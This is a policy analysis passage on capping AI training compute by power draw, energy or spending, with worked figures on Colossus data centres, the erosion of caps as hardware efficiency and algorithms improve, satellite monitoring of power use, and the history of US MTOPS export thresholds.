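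The ratios also differ between chip generations. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* covers the data centre in Memphis that xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in 2024. In September of that year, the site had the equivalent of exactly 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI puts its IT power at 139 MW, not 122 MW. The site's total power depends on the multiplier used for cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.4 for most companies outside the largest cloud providers, which gives 195 MW. Pilz and colleagues assume 1.10 for 2025, which gives 153 MW. The example's 175 MW is about halfway between the two.

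All these figures describe capacity, the most a site can draw. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. If a quota limited average draw to 175 MW, a party whose equipment averaged 70% of capacity could install 250 MW.

The last option is to cap energy, which is power used over time:

*FLOP per year = FLOP per joule × joules per year*

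Running 175 MW for a year takes about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours, and the example's 100-day run takes 420 million. An energy cap limits total use over a period, so a party could build a site twice as large and finish the same run in 50 days. But it also limits how long a party can keep its chips running, which a power cap doesn't. This matters because training compute can grow much faster than power draw. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 drew about 19 MW during training, four times as much as GPT-3, but took 68 times as many operations. Most of the remaining factor of 17 must have come from longer runs and better utilisation, more than from better chips.

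### How fast computing per watt improves

Pilz and colleagues find that in leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit speed per watt of facility power grew by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 1.43). Epoch AI found a somewhat higher rate for the chips alone in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

Those studies mostly predate the chips that data centres installed in 2025 and 2026. A rate that includes the newer chips follows from two records. Since mid-2024, the IT power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Over almost the same period, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count. Computing speed per watt has therefore grown by

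*2^(12/7 − 12/10) ≈ 1.43 per year*

Both doubling times are rounded to whole months, so any rate from about 1.26 to 1.63 would fit them. A reasonable middle value for *h* is 1.4, with 1.34 as the low case.

Some published figures that appear to measure *h* also include other kinds of progress. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes energy per AI task as falling faster than any efficiency gain in energy history. But a task also takes less energy when developers find a smaller model that can do it. The erosion formula already counts better algorithms in *a*, so using this figure for *h* would count them twice.

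### Two data centres in Memphis

xAI's two Colossus sites offer a check on the trend, though the obvious comparison is wrong. Pilz and colleagues put the first site at 200,000 chips and about 300 MW in March 2025. By November 2026, the second had 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gave its power as 946 MW. Dividing chips by megawatts suggests that computing per watt grew 2.4-fold in 20 months, or 1.68-fold a year.

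But the 300 MW figure covers the whole facility, while the 946 MW figure covers only the computing equipment. The 946 MW figure is also out of date. It describes the site in June 2026, when Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 1.1 million H100-equivalents there. A newer Epoch AI count gives 1,246 MW for the site at its present size. The table puts every stage on the same basis, with speed measured in 8-bit arithmetic.

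| Site and date | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, March 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 719 |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | 1,163 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,175 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,184 |

The gain from March 2025 to November 2026 is now 1.65-fold, or a factor of 1.35 a year. This closely matches the trend, but the match depends on the dates chosen, because nearly all of the gain came in one step, when xAI moved from the H100 generation to the GB200. Comparing March with October 2025 gives a factor of 2.2 a year. Measuring from September 2024, when the first site already had the same efficiency as in March 2025, to November 2026 gives 1.26.

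The next step, from the GB200 to the GB300, brought no gain in 8-bit speed per watt. The owner's stock-market filing lists 210 MW for a cluster of 110,000 GB200s and 220 MW for the same number of GB300s. Epoch AI credits both clusters with the same 8-bit speed, so the newer one is about 5% less efficient. The GB300 cluster would compare better in 4-bit arithmetic or on tasks that depend on memory. Parties to a power quota should expect the computing power it allows to change little for a year or two and then jump sharply, as it would under a raw chip count.

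The ratios depend on chip specifications, company statements and estimates of how much power servers need, and none of the figures comes from a meter. For the first site, Pilz and colleagues' method gives 284 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI's figure is 278 MW. The totals for the facility would differ more, at about 310 and 390 MW respectively, because the two groups assume different overheads for cooling and electrical losses.

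### Where the gains come from

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, model the energy that conventional chips need for each operation. (CMOS is the standard way of building transistors into a chip.) They divide it between transistors that switch on and off and wires that carry data between them:

*energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)*

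Smaller transistors take less energy to switch and sit closer together, which shortens the wires. Lower voltage helps even more, since halving it cuts the energy lost in the wires to a quarter. Fewer bits per number mean fewer switches and wires, and the model assumes that energy is proportional to the square of the number of bits. Pilz and colleagues measured the 1.34 figure with the format held at 16 bits, so it excludes this one-time gain.

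Data movement may become the harder problem. At the pessimistic end of the model's ranges, the wires use about 22 times as much energy as the transistors. Chip designers would then gain little from better transistors unless they also shortened the wires or lowered the voltage.

Cooling has contributed much less. Pilz and colleagues assume that the ratio of facility power to IT power in AI data centres fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. That improved efficiency by 11%, while total efficiency grew almost sixfold. The ratio can't fall below 1, so a site at 1.10 can gain at most another 10%.

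The gains from better chips also have a limit. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the maximum is 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. They put the chance that progress ends before that point at 50%, and their overall range is 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency kept growing 1.34- to 1.4-fold a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2040, with a full range from the mid-2030s to the mid-2040s. Progress would probably slow well before the limit. Ho and colleagues call their model a first pass, and it covers only conventional chips. Adiabatic designs, which recover some of the energy they use, might go further.

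A power quota would then, in the long run, become a limit on training compute. At the central estimate, the example's 175 MW could never yield more than about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, whoever made the chips. But that is 200 times the compute of the example's original run, and at *a* = 3, better algorithms alone would provide a 200-fold gain in less than five years. The limit is too high to help maintain a ceiling on capabilities, though it might be useful in an agreement that also stopped research on algorithms.

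### Getting more computing from the same load

Under a cap on facility power, a party can use less power for cooling and run more chips with the power it saves. Google's data centres averaged a ratio of facility to IT power of 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A 175 MW site that lowered its ratio from 1.4 to 1.09 could raise its IT power from 125 to 161 MW and run 28% more chips. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, because cooling takes a larger share of power on hot days than on average, but it could still equal almost a year of hardware progress.

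A cap on IT power would remove that gain, although a party could still save power on the ordinary processors and switches around its AI chips. A cap on rated chip power would remove that saving too. But inspectors would then have to identify and count every chip, so they might as well count H100-equivalents, which would avoid the erosion from better hardware. Manufacturers could also give a chip a lower power rating for customers under a quota.

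If the quota limits the power a site draws rather than the power it could draw, a party can own more chips than it runs. The example's owner could switch off its 100,000 H100s and use the 139 MW of IT power to run about 64,000 GB200s, equivalent to 162,000 H100s. On the day it left the agreement, it could turn the H100s back on and have the equivalent of 262,000, provided it had enough power and cooling. A party with enough money could also buy extra chips and run them all slowly at lower voltage, which takes less energy per operation.

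Data centres often do several kinds of work at once, so a cloud company with a large ordinary computing business could add AI chips and attribute their power use to web hosting or storage. Inspectors could count the full load of any site that has AI chips, but this would penalise companies for housing AI chips with ordinary servers, and those companies would soon separate them.

A limit per site is weaker still. Epoch AI has described how a developer could spread one 10 GW training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The limit therefore has to apply to a party's total power draw, including the small sites that are hardest to find.

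### What outsiders can see

Supporters of a power quota can answer that power is easier to monitor than anything else in the chain. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the cooling equipment is usually outdoors. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and substations in satellite images, then estimates IT power from the number and size of the cooling fans. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit document. Permits also help at other American sites, because operators usually need one for the exhaust from backup generators.

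For Colossus 2 in June 2026, three sources of evidence gave similar estimates: about 850 MW of IT power from the cooling equipment, 900 MW from the generating equipment and 946 MW from the company's filing. But inspectors who relied on the local utility's records might have been badly wrong, because xAI had installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to power the site sooner.

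Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is impressive for work done without access to the sites, but that factor equals a full year of hardware progress. A few estimates are badly wrong. Epoch AI once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, more than the building could have held. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips yet have no obvious fans outside. By Epoch AI's estimate, its database covers about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30 to 78%. The database isn't meant to list every site, so the rest isn't necessarily hidden, but nobody has yet shown that outsiders could find it all.

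Electricity meters would solve most of the accuracy problem if states let inspectors install them. Because a meter measures only electricity, it reveals nothing about a model's design or training data, so a state might accept one more readily than an inspection of its chips. But it also doesn't measure how much computing is done with that electricity. If a site kept drawing 175 MW while its owner replaced H100s with GB200s, the reading would not change, although the computing speed would rise by 60%.

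Outside observers also need to check often. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Its IT power is almost exactly the same as the example cluster's.

### The 175 MW cap over three years

A limit of 175 MW would not have constrained the largest training runs until recently. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about as much compute as the example's run and drew about 110 MW, by Epoch AI's estimate.

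The H100s in the example are no longer the most efficient chips, so their owner could get more compute from the same power quota without waiting for better chips to be released. Replacing them with the chips in Colossus 2 would multiply speed by 1.65 at the same IT power. Cutting the ratio of facility to IT power from 1.4 to 1.2 would multiply it by another 1.17. Together, these changes would raise the compute of the 100-day run from 3.4 × 10^26 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

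The table leaves out those one-time gains. It assumes that the parties based the 175 MW on the best chips available, that they replace their chips as soon as better ones appear, and that *h* is 1.4 and *a* is 3. The last column gives the limit that would keep effective compute at its starting value.

| Years after the start | FLOP in a 100-day run | Effective compute | Limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
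| 0 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 175 MW |
| 1 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 42 MW |
| 2 | 6.7 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^27 | 9.9 MW |
| 3 | 9.3 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2.4 MW |

Under a power quota, effective compute doubles in a little under six months. After three years it has grown 74-fold, or 65-fold in the low case of *h* = 1.34, compared with 27-fold under a quota in FLOP. A party that replaced its chips gradually would take longer to reach that growth.

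The last column weakens the argument that power is easy to see. After two years, the cap would have to fall below about 10 MW, the smallest draw that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect. From then on, a party could build a secret second site as large as its whole quota, and satellites would probably miss it.

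## Quotas set in money

A spending cap limits only the first step from a budget to a trained model, so every later step can still improve. But it stops growth in spending, which has been the main source of growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If budgets had stayed flat and prices had fallen as they did, compute would have grown only about 1.43-fold a year (5 / 3.5).

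### What counts as spending

A quota could cap what a party pays for AI hardware, what it would cost to rent the hardware for a training run, or everything the party spends on developing AI.

Hardware purchases are the easiest to trace because so few companies sell the hardware, but drafters have to define what counts as hardware. The chip prices behind the $2.6 billion example exclude servers, networks and buildings. If a treaty excluded them too, a manufacturer could sell its chips cheaply and charge more for the equipment that connects them. A purchase cap also doesn't cover rented chips, including those in countries outside the agreement.

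The rental cost of a run is its chip-hours multiplied by an hourly price. The example run, 100 days on 100,000 H100s, uses 240 million chip-hours. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) introduces an index of H100 prices on one-year rental contracts, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so the cost of the same run would have risen from $408 million to $564 million. The earlier estimate of $340 million used rental prices for a newer chip.

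Total development spending also includes salaries, data and offices, so it tracks compute least closely. Epoch AI tried to divide the spending of three companies, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but couldn't separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Inspectors with access to the accounts would be better able to separate these costs. But a party could still move money from salaries to chips without changing its total, and this becomes more attractive as AI systems take over research work.

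The example's budget of $2.6 billion is small by current standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, gives Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure as nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $2.6 billion would last less than four weeks, though Anthropic's figure presumably includes running its models for customers.

### How a yearly cap builds up a stock

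If the cap applies to purchases per year, the party keeps the chips it bought in earlier years. Suppose it starts with nothing and spends $2.6 billion at once and again every year. If *h* is the yearly growth in computing speed per dollar, then after *t* years it owns

*100,000 × (1 + h + h² + … + h^t) H100-equivalents*

With *h* = 1.49, that is 249,000 after one year and 802,000 after three, of which the latest purchase accounts for 331,000. The total stock levels off relative to new purchases because each year's money buys much more than the last year's. If a party never scrapped a chip, its stock would approach about three times its latest purchase. If it scrapped chips after five years, the stock would approach about 2.6 times. Accumulation therefore multiplies compute once, over the first few years, after which the quota erodes at the usual rate of *h × a*.

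Owners keep old chips. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and some of the renewals run through 2028.

An agreement could instead cap the value of all the chips a party holds, but it would need a rule for valuing old ones. Book value is a poor choice. Under the six-year depreciation that some cloud companies use, a chip counts for half its price after three years and for nothing after six, even if it runs as fast as ever. Current market value is better, but it changes with demand.

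### How much more a dollar buys each year

Epoch AI measured the growth in 2026 from quarterly sales of 24 types of chip between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, it calculated

*performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)*

TPP makes speeds in different number formats comparable, and the formula weights each chip by its share of spending, so Nvidia's chips dominate the result. Prices are for the chip alone, in constant 2025 dollars. Fitting a constant growth rate to the twelve quarters gives 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36 to 66%, or 45% a year without the inflation adjustment.

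Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the first quarter of 2023, the average dollar bought 0.92 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price, based on Epoch AI's figures for each chip, weighted by spending. That ratio reached 1.03 in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.27 a year later. In the last quarter of 2025 it rose only 2 or 3%, to 2.33. The newest chip, the GB300, already accounted for more than half of all spending by then, so another period of slow growth may have begun.

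Over the whole period, the average grew 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted curve is steeper because most of the growth came late. A buyer who always chose Nvidia's newest chip would have seen about 47% growth a year, from 0.80 for an H100 in early 2023 to 2.33 for a GB300. So 1.49 is a fair middle value for *h*, but a poor forecast for any single year.

It may also be out of date. The study ends in 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete, and 2026 brought a shortage. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for some kinds of memory were heading toward four or five times their level a year earlier, and that manufacturers raised AI server prices by much more than the cost of the parts had risen. Epoch AI's method would miss some of this even with newer sales data, because it gives every chip except the H100 a single price for its whole time on the market.

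Older estimates are lower. Epoch AI studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or 33% growth a year. For chips common in machine-learning research, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI called a doubling time below two years implausible in that study, but the new figure is 1.7 years. In *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, Rahman (2024) found that speed per dollar for leading AI chips grew at a rate similar to the earlier 33%.

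Some of the difference comes from definitions. The study of 470 chips used 32-bit speed, which leaves out the gains from number formats with fewer bits. Epoch AI calculated the 30% figure from prices that include each chip's share of the server, so a quota on complete servers might erode more slowly than one on bare chips. Gundlach and colleagues report that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls much faster, five- to tenfold a year, but that rate can't serve as *h* because it includes the effect of better algorithms.

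### What a dollar buys from different sellers

Some pairs of chips have a wider gap in performance per dollar than the sevenfold one between the GB300 and the H20. The table applies Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 to the example's $2.6 billion.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | H100-equivalents for $2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 | 32,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
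| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 176,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 233,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 438,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 588,000 |

A dollar spent on the TPU buys 18 times as much peak speed as one spent on the H20. The H20 ranks last because of export controls. It has about 15% of an H100's 16-bit speed, but Nvidia didn't cut the price in proportion. These figures imply that Chinese buyers paid nearly half as much for an H20 as others paid for an H100.

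At the top, much of the gap comes from who takes the profit. Nvidia's customers pay the cost of making the chip plus Nvidia's high margin. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only what their manufacturing partners charge, which includes a smaller margin. Epoch AI warns that this makes the TPU and Trainium look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. It doesn't say how much of the gap is margin and how much is better engineering for the price.

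Under a quota on money actually paid, Google could therefore own far more compute than a rival that buys from Nvidia, which would give the rival good reason to merge with a chip designer. Google has also begun to sell TPUs to other companies, and Epoch AI plans to adjust its prices to the average that all TPU customers pay. A treaty would need a similar rule, or the same chip would use up more of Anthropic's quota than of Google's.

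Drafters could ignore actual prices and charge every party a standard price per unit of speed. That would remove the unfairness, but if the standard price never changed, the quota would be a TPP quota expressed in dollars.

### How a quota changes prices

Buyers spent about $60 billion on the chips covered by Epoch AI's study in the last quarter of 2025. If an agreement halved that spending, but factories kept making as many chips and sellers halved their prices, buyers would get the same chips as before. The quota would reduce the manufacturers' profits without reducing anyone's compute.

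How far prices would fall depends on the sellers' margins, since nobody will make chips at a loss for long. If the whole gap between the GB300 and the TPU v6e were margin, Nvidia could cut its price by 60%. The actual cut would probably be smaller, because the two chips also differ in design and a manufacturer facing less demand would make fewer chips as well as lower prices. Still, a spending cap calculated from today's prices would probably allow more chips than its drafters planned.

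A limit on supply has the opposite effect. H100 rents rose from $1.70 to $2.35 without any quota, because demand outgrew the number of chips available. After five months, a fixed rental budget would have bought 28% less compute, even though the H100 was by then more than three years old. Export controls are a more direct example. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide that cites Reuters, reports that Chinese black-market prices for restricted chips more than doubled between January and June 2026.

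An agreement that limited chip production as well as spending could therefore make the spending cap much tighter than the parties intended. For a capability ceiling, that is an error on the safe side. But it would last only as long as the chip scarcity, and the parties would probably press for a higher cap in the meantime. If they got one and prices then fell, the new cap would allow far more compute than the original agreement did.

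### Inflation, currencies and subsidies

Adjusting a compute quota for inflation, as many contracts do with sums of money, makes its erosion slightly worse. The adjustment raises *h* from 1.45 to 1.49, so after three years the adjusted quota permits about 8% more compute than an unadjusted one. Drafters who want a ceiling should therefore keep the sum fixed.

Exchange rates matter when a state can buy chips at home. Suppose both parties have a quota of $2.6 billion, and one buys from a domestic manufacturer that charges in the local currency. If that currency loses 10% against the dollar, the quota is worth 11% more in that currency and buys 11% more of the same chips at unchanged prices. Setting each quota in the party's own currency removes this effect but exposes the quota to local inflation.

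Subsidies are harder to deal with. If a government pays the manufacturer a third of the price of every chip, developers under a quota on what they pay can buy 50% more chips. Inspectors could add the subsidy back if they knew about it. But states also support chipmakers through cheap loans, land and electricity, and a state-owned manufacturer can charge less than its costs. Trade officials argue about such calculations for years, so counting the chips would be quicker.

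### Dollar tests in American law

Two American states have used dollar amounts to decide which AI models a law covers. These tests only triggered safety duties, but they show what a legal definition of compute cost involves.

California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Developers were to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. For fine-tuned versions of these models, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. From 2026, the dollar amounts would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. A state agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but not the dollar amount, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. The bill failed (CalMatters,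 *SB 1047*, 2024) when the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 had no dollar test. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it also covered any model expected to be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This amounted to a limit on effective compute, and it would have covered smaller and smaller training runs as algorithms improved. The dollar test that replaced it would have exempted larger and larger runs as compute got cheaper. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, $100 million buys about 10^26. If rental prices followed the chip trend, three years later a developer could have used 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP and stayed below the inflation-adjusted limit. That makes sense for a law meant to spare smaller companies, but a limit meant to cap capability has to allow less compute as algorithms improve.

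New York's legislature passed a similar test in the RAISE Act. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million. Its duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The bill did not adjust these amounts for inflation. It counted only the compute cost of the final training run, using average published US cloud prices.

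Valuing compute at market prices solves the problem of internal pricing, since a company that makes its own chips must use the same prices as everyone else. But the market price is hard to determine. SemiAnalysis explains that most rentals are long contracts negotiated in private, and that posted prices often lag behind them. IntuitionLabs cites posted H100 prices from $1.38 to $11.68 an hour in March 2026. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, so the same run would cost $97 million at the lowest price and $820 million at the highest. Under either bill, the developer itself would have made the first assessment, which had to be reasonable.

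An average price also depends on which chips it includes. Sarı (2026) tracks posted prices from 75 providers in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise came from changes in which chips were on offer. An average across all groups could rise or fall depending on how many old chips remained on the market.

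New York dropped its compute-cost tests before they took effect. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to revise it, and signed the revision in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revised text from the New York State Senate takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations alone, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. The heavier duties apply to developers whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's SB 53 has the same revenue test.

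This amount isn't adjusted for inflation either, though from 2028 the office that administers the law can recommend changes in a yearly report. Revenue is much easier to audit than the market value of a training run, but it has little to do with compute. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a larger model than any competitor and still avoid the heavier duties.

### The $2.6 billion cap over three years

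Even at the start, the owner in the example could have bought more compute with the $2.6 billion by choosing GB300s, which would have provided the equivalent of 233,000 H100s. The table excludes this gain. It assumes that the parties based the sum on the best chips available, that *h* is 1.49 and that *a* is 3. For each year, it compares what $2.6 billion buys at that year's prices with everything a party would own if it had spent that sum at the start and again every year. Both columns of effective compute are for a 100-day run.

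| Years after the start | H100-equivalents for $2.6 billion | Effective compute, that year's purchase | Effective compute, all chips since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 149,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 222,000 | 6.8 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 331,000 | 3.0 × 10^28 | 7.4 × 10^28 |

After three years, a single purchase gives 89 times the original effective compute, and the accumulated chips give more than 200 times. With Epoch AI's interval for *h*, the figure for a single purchase would be between 68 and 123. The timing of new chips could matter more. The factor would be about 32 if all three years resembled 2023, when performance per dollar hardly grew, and about 216 if they all resembled the Blackwell years.

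To keep effective compute at its starting level, the parties would have to lower the limit on the total value of chips held, at current prices, from $2.6 billion to $580 million after one year, $130 million after two and $29 million after three. Lowering only the limit on new purchases would not be enough, because better algorithms would triple what a party could do with its first year's chips by the second year. Even if it bought no more chips, it would have to scrap or sell two thirds of them to return to the original level.

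## What happened to earlier limits on computing power

In 1991, the US Commerce Department began to limit computer exports by the number of operations a machine could perform per second. Exporters needed a licence to sell machines above the limit to certain countries, because militaries use fast computers to design weapons and manage battles. Unlike a compute quota, the limit applied to each machine, so a country could import as many slower machines as it liked. But officials had the same problem of keeping a fixed number meaningful while hardware improved.

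### The MTOPS thresholds

The first unit was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, a computer's rating depended mostly on its processor's clock rate. It left out how fast the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. In December 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. They still thought the unit worked for single processors, but advised re-evaluating any such measure every two years.

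From 1996, the limits depended on the destination. Western Europe and Japan faced none, while Iran and Libya could buy essentially nothing. The table shows the limits for about 50 countries in between, including China, Russia and India, except for the first two rows, which applied to exports more generally. The figures come from GAO and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service study. From 1996 until August 2000, military buyers had lower limits than the civilian limits shown, starting at 2,000 MTOPS.

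| Date | Licence required above (MTOPS) | Increase | Time since last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold | about 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7-fold | about 2 years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold | 42 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold | 6 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold | 5 months |
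| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold | 12 months |

Over the whole decade, the limit roughly doubled every year. From 1996, when the categories became comparable, it grew 27-fold in six years, or 1.73-fold a year. It stayed the same for the first three and a half of those years and grew only in the last two and a half.

Ordinary processors improved more slowly than that. In August 2000, the fastest one on the mass market was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000. The tops of the two ranges differ by a factor of three over four years, or about 1.32 a year, though the comparison is inexact because the first range is for the fastest processor and the second is for most new desktops.

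The last two increases came mainly from manufacturers putting more processors into an ordinary server. When officials chose the limit of 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, they already expected a 6,100-MTOPS processor that autumn. The January 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS was the rating of a popular server with 32 Itanium processors of 6,500 MTOPS each. Those processors were only 7% faster than the one expected in 2000, but the limit was almost seven times as high. A limit that follows the market rises with the number of processors in a machine as well as their speed.

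### Why officials raised the limits

Officials tried to set each limit just above what manufacturers were about to sell in large numbers. For the August 2000 revision, they asked companies which processors would be in mass production within six months. They expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the limit at 28,000. They reasoned that nobody can control a product that factories turn out by the tens of thousands each month. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which put the change into effect, calls 28,000 MTOPS "a realistic and enforceable control level".

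The computer industry also argued that licences would only shift sales to foreign competitors. GAO had found little sign of this a few years earlier. Its *Export Controls*, testimony on a 1998 study, says American manufacturers reported losing no sales in the restricted countries to foreign firms. It also suggests that those countries couldn't freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere.

GAO's main objection was that the government had considered which computers were available but not the dangers they posed. A 1997 law, the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, required the President to send Congress a report justifying each change to the limit. The report had to cover all military uses of computers up to the new limit and their effect on national security. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on machines of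 up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report of August 2000 mentioned 22 applications and didn't assess how any of them would affect national security. GAO made similar complaints about the next two increases. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) added that the increase to 190,000 MTOPS would let countries buy computers that they had struggled to build themselves.

The Defense Department replied in 2006 that military applications were too numerous, and computers changed too fast, for a complete assessment to be practical. It also pointed out that a computer is useful for only three to six years. GAO answered that a machine too old for the American government might still be valuable to another country's military. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention a case that supports GAO. The designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the speed of later mass-produced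 Pentium chips. Once Pentiums were widespread, it was hopeless to restrict that much computing power, even though it was still just as useful for designing fighters.

### Waiting for Congress

The same law slowed the revisions. It introduced a second threshold, above which exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before a sale. If the department or any of three others objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise the licence threshold immediately, but a new notification threshold took effect only 180 days after he reported to Congress.

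The 180-day wait before a new threshold took effect was long when revisions were so frequent. The increase to 12,500 MTOPS that President Clinton announced in February 2000 took effect on August 14. Sixteen days later, he reported to Congress that the threshold should be 28,000. That level applied from February 26, 2001, but by then he had already asked for 85,000. Congress had meanwhile cut the wait to 60 days, so the 85,000 threshold replaced the 28,000 one after 22 days, on March 20, according to *High Performance Computer Export*, a copy of a Commerce Department notice.

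While they waited, exporters had to notify the government of any sale above 12,500 MTOPS to the restricted countries, although a licence was mandatory only above 28,000. The four-processor computers that manufacturers expected to sell that autumn were rated at about 24,000 MTOPS, so selling them to those countries would require notice but not necessarily a licence.

Coordination with other countries took longer. In 1993, the United States raised the limit in its supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan protested and would accept only 1,500. From 1996, the main forum was the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some 40 states coordinate their export controls. Its members agreed on a revised control list in December 2002, and the United States adopted the matching level of 190,000 MTOPS a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003).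 The members agreed on another increase in December 2009, but the President did not report to Congress until February 2011, according to *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* by the export-compliance firm Visual Compliance. That 14-month delay was longer than most intervals between revisions around 2000.

### How clusters got around the limit

By the late 1990s, anyone with enough ordinary computers could link them into a cluster and divide a large calculation among them. GAO reported in 2000 that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new licence limit. The networking equipment added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the computers, and the necessary software was widely available. GAO concluded that the controls were "ineffective" because they applied to individual machines, so a country could buy as many uncontrolled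 machines as it wanted.

Clusters were only a partial substitute for supercomputers. At best, they performed about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines. Without a vendor's software, scheduling hundreds of jobs and moving their data took a lot of manual work. GAO noted that this would be less of an obstacle in countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour, such as India and China. A limit on single machines could still work for calculations that can't be split into parts that run at the same time.

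Clusters also exposed a fault in the unit. Adding up the MTOPS of 100 linked computers overstates what they can do together, because they spend time handing out tasks and exchanging results. But ignoring the links means assessing each computer separately, and each one seems harmless by itself.

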